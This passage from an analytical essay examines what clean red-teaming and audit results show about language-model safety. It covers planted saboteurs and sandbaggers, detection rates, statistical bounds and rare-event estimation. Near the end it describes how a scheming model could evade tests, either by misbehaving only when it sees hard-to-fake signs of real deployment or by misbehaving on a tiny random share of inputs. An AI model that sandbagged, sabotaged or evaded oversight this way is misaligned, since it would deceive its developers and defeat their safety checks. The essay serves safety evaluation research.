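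With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The average success rate across all tools also varied with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, from 22.2% for the hardest type of model to 51.3% for the easiest.

The detection rates behind these averages differ widely between behaviours. The chat-only agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If a model had one of these two behaviours, with equal probability, the chance that five runs would all miss it is 11% when calculated from the separate rates, but only 1% when calculated from their average of 60%.

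Another tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor. This agent's overall success rate was lower, at 30.9%, but it found deference in 41 of 64 runs and concern for animal welfare in 37. For these two behaviours, two chat-only runs would both miss 27% of the time, while a chat-only run and one with Petri transcripts would both miss 15% of the time. A second search that tends to miss different behaviours can therefore be more useful than one with a higher average success rate.

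In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two benign ones. A human auditor who had about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but it was lost in the report and averages.

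The table shows how likely a similar failure would still be after a clean result at each of these detection rates, assuming a 50% chance before the search and no false alarms.

| Search | Planted failures found | Chance of a failure after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one agent | 13% of runs | 47% |
| Anthropic, combined agents | 42% of runs | 37% |
| Anthropic, red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 | 23% |
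| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% of runs | 39% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | 30% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, with a person | 3 of 3 | 0%, but up to 39% at the lower confidence limit |

The figures for the *AuditBench* agent probably overstate how well it would do in a real search. It was told that each model had a hidden behaviour, so it never had to decide whether a model had one, and it could make ten guesses.

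#### False alarms

Tests that include benign models show this decision can be difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. They gave auditors two such models and three benign ones, some with odd but harmless behaviors meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They flagged all three benign models and one sandbagger, and cleared the other sandbagger.

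In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought out a sandbagger's full ability, but it sometimes improved benign models too. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

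*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found a similar problem with an automated auditor. When the prompt forbade models to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that a model without a hidden quirk had none. It usually reported a vague, benign-sounding goal that would fit most models.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

A detection rate for planted failures is useful only if the search does about as well on natural ones. In many cases, planted failures are probably easier to find, because developers usually plant them with a short round of extra training on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained this way and found that it leaves clear traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may therefore be easier to audit than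 ones whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

The saboteurs in Anthropic's test were also easy to catch in some respects, because they did not try to hide and sometimes wrote openly about their goal. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit can catch an overt saboteur.

Other planted failures may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might notice it. Sandbagging that arises by accident might leave more evidence, though a model that reasons about its strategy could also adapt to the test.

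Researchers have tested the same attack on planted and natural failures for the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, which allows a rough comparison. The attack found 60% of the planted failures, but only about 35% of the natural failures now known on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100, based on the earlier table. A tester who used the planted rate as q would have overestimated the search's chance of finding a natural failure, though 60% was still low enough to show that the search was weak.

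People also tend to plant the kinds of failure they already have in mind. If the search overlooks the same kinds of failure that they do, it can find every planted failure and still miss a natural one. Planted failures can therefore measure q only for known kinds of failure. A developer could reduce this problem by asking an outside team to choose the failures, or by checking whether the search would have found natural failures that other people discovered later.

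CSET suggests a simpler comparison: running the same exercise on a version of the model without safeguards. This would show whether testers can recognise harmful output and operate their tools. But an unguarded model fails easily, so success on it is weak evidence about q for a well-guarded one, just as an attack can pass an image test that is too easy.

### What developers report

To weigh a failure-free result, a reader needs to know what counted as a failure, how many independent trials there were, what the trials had in common, how often the same search finds a known failure, and how often it wrongly flags a harmless model. Kaur proposes a 22-entry form that covers most of this. Its last entry is whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible benchmark.

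Published reports have often left out basic numbers. Kaur checked nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025. They gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials for only one result, and never gave enough information to tell how far the trials depended on one another. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a figure closer to what users experience.

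Some newer evaluation reports give more detail. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports using 17 scenarios and finding that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. UK AISI found no confirmed research sabotage in four frontier models. It also reported how often models could tell its tests from real use, which helps a reader judge whether recognising the tests could have affected the result. To convert the clean result into a probability, the reader would also need to know how often the same test detects a model that does sabotage research. Anthropic's test with three saboteurs gives such a rate for its own audit, but the estimate is very uncertain.

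In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six real exercises and found no common standard for what to test or disclose. Testers with limited time sometimes returned to the same subjects because harmful outputs were easy to get there, and left harder subjects untested. The researchers argue that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

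*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often can't support claims that one system is safer than another. Studies define success differently, and some count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Two reports can therefore give very different rates for equally safe models, and finding no failures with one attempt per attack is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none with 100.

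Defenders of red-teaming give good reasons to keep searching, but their reasons support the value of the failures found more than the value of a clean result. They say that red-teaming finds real problems and that developers fix them. Kaur describes it as the only systematic check on the release of manifestly dangerous systems. Anthropic reports that, after its models had improved substantially on an earlier blackmail test, a broader search of simulated workplaces found new kinds of harmful behaviour. In an expert survey cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before releasing powerful models.

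Developers also have reason to withhold details because, as CSET notes, publishing test methods can expose proprietary data or help attackers. These concerns apply less to detection and false-alarm rates. A developer can report that its auditors found 20 of 25 planted failures and wrongly flagged 2 of 25 harmless models without revealing any prompt that works on the released model. With those rates, a clean result would divide the odds of a similar failure by about 4.6, so a reader who had put the probability of one at 50% would lower it to about 18%.

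## Do failure-free tests bound the failures users will meet?

A test that finds no failures can put an upper bound on how often users will meet one, but it cannot show that none exist. The bound is valid only if the test inputs represent those the model will receive in use, and attackers can deliberately send inputs unlike the ones tested.

### Existence and frequency

Testing a sample of inputs can bound how often failures occur in use, but it can't rule out every failing input, because any untested input might fail. The failure rate is an average over the *deployment distribution*, the probabilities with which inputs occur in real use, including misuse. An untested input that users almost never send therefore barely affects the rate.

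Suppose a tester draws m inputs independently from the deployment distribution and judges one reply to each. If k of the replies are failures, the Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, gives an upper limit on the failure rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this method to limit the share of attacks that a safety filter misses. The limit is

Beta⁻¹(1 − β; k + 1, m − k),

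where β is the accepted chance that the limit is too low, and Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function. With β at 5%, ten failures in 100 inputs give a limit of about 16%. With no failures, the formula becomes 1 − β^(1/m), which is close to the 3/m of the rule of three. A clean result on 3,000 inputs therefore gives a limit of 0.1%.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or the shape of the landscape. For example, it would be correct for the twenty-switch model if users chose settings at random, because only about one use in a million would fail.

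A low failure rate can still mean many failures. At a billion queries a day, a rate of 0.1% is a million failures a day. To show that the average is below one failure a day, a tester would need about three billion tests without a failure.

Finding an input that triggers a failure also does not show how often the failure occurs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

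Even a very rare failure can matter if an attacker can find it. Suppose ordinary users send a model's only failing prompt once in a billion queries. If someone discovers it and posts it online, and copies then make up 1% of all queries, the failure rate rises to 1%. The earlier estimate was correct for the old deployment distribution, but the attacker changed the distribution. A tester concerned about such attackers needs to know whether any failing input exists that an attacker could find.

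### A clean test on the wrong distribution

Even without attackers, a clean test on one distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another. This argument shows why:

1. Choose a set of inputs S that has probability t in the tests and probability d in use.
2. Suppose that the model fails on every input in S and nowhere else.
3. The chance that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − t)^n.
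4. The chance that a user's query causes a failure is d.
5. If t is tiny, the tests will probably be clean however large d is.

For example, a model might fail on every prompt in a certain language. If one test prompt in 100,000 is in that language, 1,000 tests will find no failure 99% of the time. But if a fifth of users write in that language, a fifth of queries will fail.

To repair the argument, we need an assumption that links the two distributions, and it is enough to assume that no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the tests, and n clean results limit it to about 3c/n. With 3,000 clean results and a c of 10, the limit is 1%. In the language example, c is at least 20,000, so the limit from 1,000 clean results is useless because it is far above 100%.

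Kaur calls the requirement that test inputs represent those in deployment "distributional validity". Similarly, in medicine, a proxy measure supports a claim about patients' outcomes only if it predicts those outcomes in the target population.

Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million. The most effective rewording raised it to 19%. A test using only the original wording would have been a poor guide to how often users who phrase the request differently would get a harmful reply.

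### Certifying whole conversations

Some researchers specify a distribution of conversations and calculate limits for it. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes one such framework, C3LLM. It represents possible prompts as points in a graph and connects prompts with related meanings. It then draws conversations in three ways, which stand for increasingly capable attackers:

1. Draw each prompt independently.
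2. Follow a path of connected prompts.
3. Choose each prompt in light of the conversation so far, moving towards a harmful request.

*Lumos* (2025), a system for writing such specifications as programs, includes a similar example with three turns. The first question can come from anywhere in the graph, and each later one is a neighbour not yet used in the conversation. In an adaptive version, the next question depends on whether the model complied with the current one.

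C3LLM uses a separate model to judge whether replies are catastrophic, then applies the Clopper–Pearson method to get lower and upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe. As with an adaptive campaign, each whole conversation has to count as one trial.

For DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit exceeded 70% on cybercrime under one way of drawing prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were safer than the other models tested. Nova Premier was safer largely because its guardrails often blocked unsafe content.

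A high lower limit on the failure rate is strong evidence of danger, because it shows that the model often fails in conversations someone could have. A low upper limit is weaker evidence of safety, because it applies only to conversations drawn from the graph and by the sampling method the researchers chose, and because the judge may miss failures.

Instead of sampling whole conversations, a tester could try to prove a lower bound on the probability that each reply is safe. If every reply is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, a conversation of k turns is safe with probability at least p^k. When p is 99%, the guaranteed probability that a 50-turn conversation is safe is only 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes tighter bounds, based on grouping conversations into types and tracking how the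 safety margin changes. In tests on six language models, measured safety was higher than the certified lower bounds.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A tester can learn more from a failure-free test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the behaviour being tested for. A model that refuses a request once may still comply in one of every thousand attempts.

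Angell and colleagues found that testing one reply per request can miss many failures. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 random replies per request, 74% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judging errors may explain part of the increase, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies 63% of the time.

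#### The method

Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a larger deployment. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000) is therefore roughly the highest value to expect among 1,000 queries. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
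2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail becomes a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern for elicitation probabilities, but do not prove it.

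For example, suppose Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for Q(10,000) and about 1 in 60 for Q(100,000). A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably have found nothing.

The forecasts cover three kinds of risk. One is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Another is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The last is the chance that n queries with one reply each produce at least one failure, which is

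1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high even if every individual probability is low.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful answer or of a keyword in it. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

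| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. The Gumbel method underestimated this probability 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

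The method did better in a smaller experiment that sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Its average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that developers give a model and measured how often the model chose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. They used only test sets in which no instruction had made the model favour a misaligned answer. The method's forecasts of how many instructions would do this were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal method.

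These results show that a failure-free test can help predict failures in a larger deployment. But the forecast depends on the worst deployment queries continuing the trend among the worst test queries. In the twenty-switch example, there would be no trend to extend, because the elicitation probability would be zero at every setting except all-off.

Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but a real deployment may involve billions of queries. They studied attackers who do not adapt. Their method also gives no measure of its own uncertainty.

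#### Sampling or optimising

Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with searches that optimise inputs to find failures. An optimiser can find failures too rare to occur in practice, which would exaggerate the danger to ordinary users. It can also miss failures if it searches the wrong kind of input or does not reach a global optimum. Forecasting does not miss failures for these reasons, but it depends on the test distribution and the fitted line. Jones and colleagues suggest weighing the assumptions of both approaches when deciding whether to deploy a model.

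A failure too rare to matter in ordinary use may be the one that matters against a determined attacker. An optimiser's failure to find any problems and a forecast that failures will be rare are therefore evidence about different questions, and neither can replace the other.

#### A later test

Angell and colleagues tested whether they could predict the worst query in a new set. They estimated the chance of a harmful reply for 7,725 reworded requests, used a random 30% as the test set and treated the other 70% as deployment queries. They could reliably predict from the test set how likely the worst deployment query was to exceed various levels of risk.

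This was an easier test than the original. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and both came from the same distribution because the data were split at random. Different wordings of the same request could also appear in both. The result supports using better estimates for individual queries, but it doesn't show that a forecast would hold across several orders of magnitude or for a different set of users.

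### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Low-probability estimation* tries to measure a failure rate that is too small for ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem for language models. Given a model M, an input distribution and a test C that returns 1 for a failure, the task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

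where x is a random input from the distribution. A clean sample of 65,536 inputs can't show whether this probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

Wu and Hilton studied small models with one to four layers. As a simple stand-in for a failure, they used the event that a particular token was the model's most likely next token. They chose tokens for which this event had a probability between 10^−9 and 10^−5, measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

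#### Searching and reweighting

One group of methods used *importance sampling*. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution q, in which failures are more common than under the original distribution p, then corrects for the change. The estimate from N draws is

(1/N) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. If q makes a failing input 1,000 times as likely as p does, that failure counts as one-thousandth. The estimate is correct on average if q gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under p.

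Wu and Hilton note that most red-teaming searches could become importance-sampling methods if the tester can calculate the weights. They adapted a word-by-word optimiser in this way. But if the search can't find a failing input, the estimated probability of failure is zero.

#### Estimating without finding a failure

The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and uses them to estimate how often the model would produce the rare output. It does not need to find an input that produces that output. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion. This version assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

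A cryptographic hash function shows why this might help. It scrambles any input into a string of bits that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but estimating the string's probability is easy if the function's outputs are treated as random. Such an estimate could warn of a failure that no search would find.

In the experiments, importance sampling gave the best estimates, activation extrapolation came second, and both beat ordinary sampling. When Parulekar and Liu (2026) later repeated the comparison on the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the search-based estimates often fell to zero for the rarest events, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate.

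Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If each of nine stages has a 10% chance given the one before, their combined probability is 10^−9, but the method only has to estimate the 10% chance at each stage. The staged method was less biased than activation extrapolation but sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. Activation extrapolation did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, as a cautious safety test might.

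#### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Other researchers hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to correct for the change. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Their method requires access to the model's weights.

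Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the event more often. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events of one simple type with probabilities below 10^−7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The researchers could check their estimates because these events had measurable probabilities. A tester can't check an estimate this way for an unknown failure in a large model.

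### When importance sampling misses a failure mode

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low when failures occur in two separate regions and the new distribution covers only one. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this for a simple case in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, and the following numbers illustrate that case.

Let X be a number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It might describe how sharply the car ahead of a self-driving car speeds up or slows down. The self-driving car crashes if X is at least 4 or at most −3, but the testers know only about the crashes at 4 and above. They therefore draw test values of X from a normal distribution centred on 4.

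| Failure region | True probability | Chance that a test draw lands there |
|---|---|---|
| X ≥ 4 | 0.0000317 | 50% |
| X ≤ −3 | 0.00135 | 1.3 in a trillion |

With 10,000 draws, the testers find about 5,000 crashes. After reweighting, they estimate a crash probability of about 0.00003, with a standard error of only 2%. The true probability is 0.00138, about 44 times as high. The chance that any of the draws reveals the other failure region is about one in 78 million.

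The method is still correct on average. If a draw did land at or below −3, its weight would be at least 485 million, and the estimated probability would exceed 48,000. Testers would almost never see such an estimate, but these overestimates exactly balance all the estimates that are too low.

In this example, ordinary sampling would expose the mistake, because 10,000 draws from the original distribution would include about 14 crashes. But if the crashes began at 8 and −6, crashes in both regions would be too rare for that check to find. The estimate would then be too low by a factor of more than a million, again with no warning.

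Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) caution in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that standard diagnostic checks may not reveal such errors. In the earlier paper's two-dimensional experiment, a common method found only one of two important failure regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but it usually reported a relative error below 5%.

They estimate an upper limit on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. The method assumes that if an input causes a failure, every input at least as extreme in all respects does too. When an input passes its test, the method therefore treats all less extreme inputs as safe, and it counts any input not covered this way as a possible failure. The assumption is plausible for some driving tests, but prompts have no obvious order from mild to extreme.

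The same danger applies to language models. Yang and colleagues write that the weights seen in training "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". If their training signal doesn't cover one way a failure can happen, the altered model may rarely produce failures of that kind, and the estimate will be too low.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is an extreme case of mismatch between test and deployment. Suppose it recognises every test and fails only on inputs it classifies as real use. Then a test input has zero probability of falling in its failure region, so neither a larger sample nor a search over test-like inputs can find a failure.

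Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* makes this argument about *scheming* models, which deliberately try to subvert their developers' safety measures. It considers a developer who thinks a model has a 20% chance of being a schemer and wants at most a 1% chance of releasing one. The test evidence would have to be about 20 times as likely from a non-schemer as from a schemer. The essay suggests that behavioural red-teaming might provide a factor of 2, but that even 10 seems hard to reach. A factor of 2 would lower the chance of a schemer only from 20% to 11%.

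One way a scheming model could pass the tests is by misbehaving only when its input contains evidence that testers would find hard to fake, such as a million-token context with research papers and experimental results from after its release. Training against artificial attacks could make this worse by teaching the model to recognise them.

The model could also misbehave on a tiny, arbitrary share of inputs, which can evade tests even if the model can't tell them from real use. Suppose testers try a million inputs and the deployment has a billion. If the model misbehaves once in 100 million inputs, the tests catch it about 1% of the time, but it misbehaves about ten times in deployment. The rule of three's limit of three failures in a million is still correct, but it allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. This strategy fails if the model gets only a few chances to cause a catastrophe,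 because it probably wouldn't misbehave on any of them.

Searching harder doesn't necessarily settle whether a model is scheming. With enough optimisation, testers can probably make an innocent model misbehave too, so a failure may not mean the model is a schemer. If they find no failures, they still need a reason to believe that the same search would have caught a schemer.

#### Replies to the argument

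In its essay, Redwood Research accepts that behavioural tests are worth running, because an early schemer might be careless and an attempt to escape could produce very strong evidence against it. But Redwood objects to relying on clean tests as proof that a model is not scheming. It recommends combining tests with safeguards that limit the harm a model can do, and suggests that even a responsible developer in a hurry should put three times as much effort into the safeguards as into the tests.

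Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to every possible deployment input, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe under it. A bound on the test rate would then give a bound on the deployment rate, but c could be enormous. If real-use inputs were a billion times as likely in deployment as in the tests, showing that fewer than 1% of uses end in catastrophe would require a test rate below 10^−11, which is rarer than the events in the experiments above. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict, so that a model couldn't meet it by accident on a strange input.

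Testers can also continue testing after release by reviewing a random sample of completed real user interactions. The model can't behave well only in the reviewed interactions, because it acted before anyone chose them. A sample with no failures then puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that period, provided that reviewers can recognise failures. However, this method finds failures only after they have happened, so it can't replace other safeguards when a single failure would be catastrophic.
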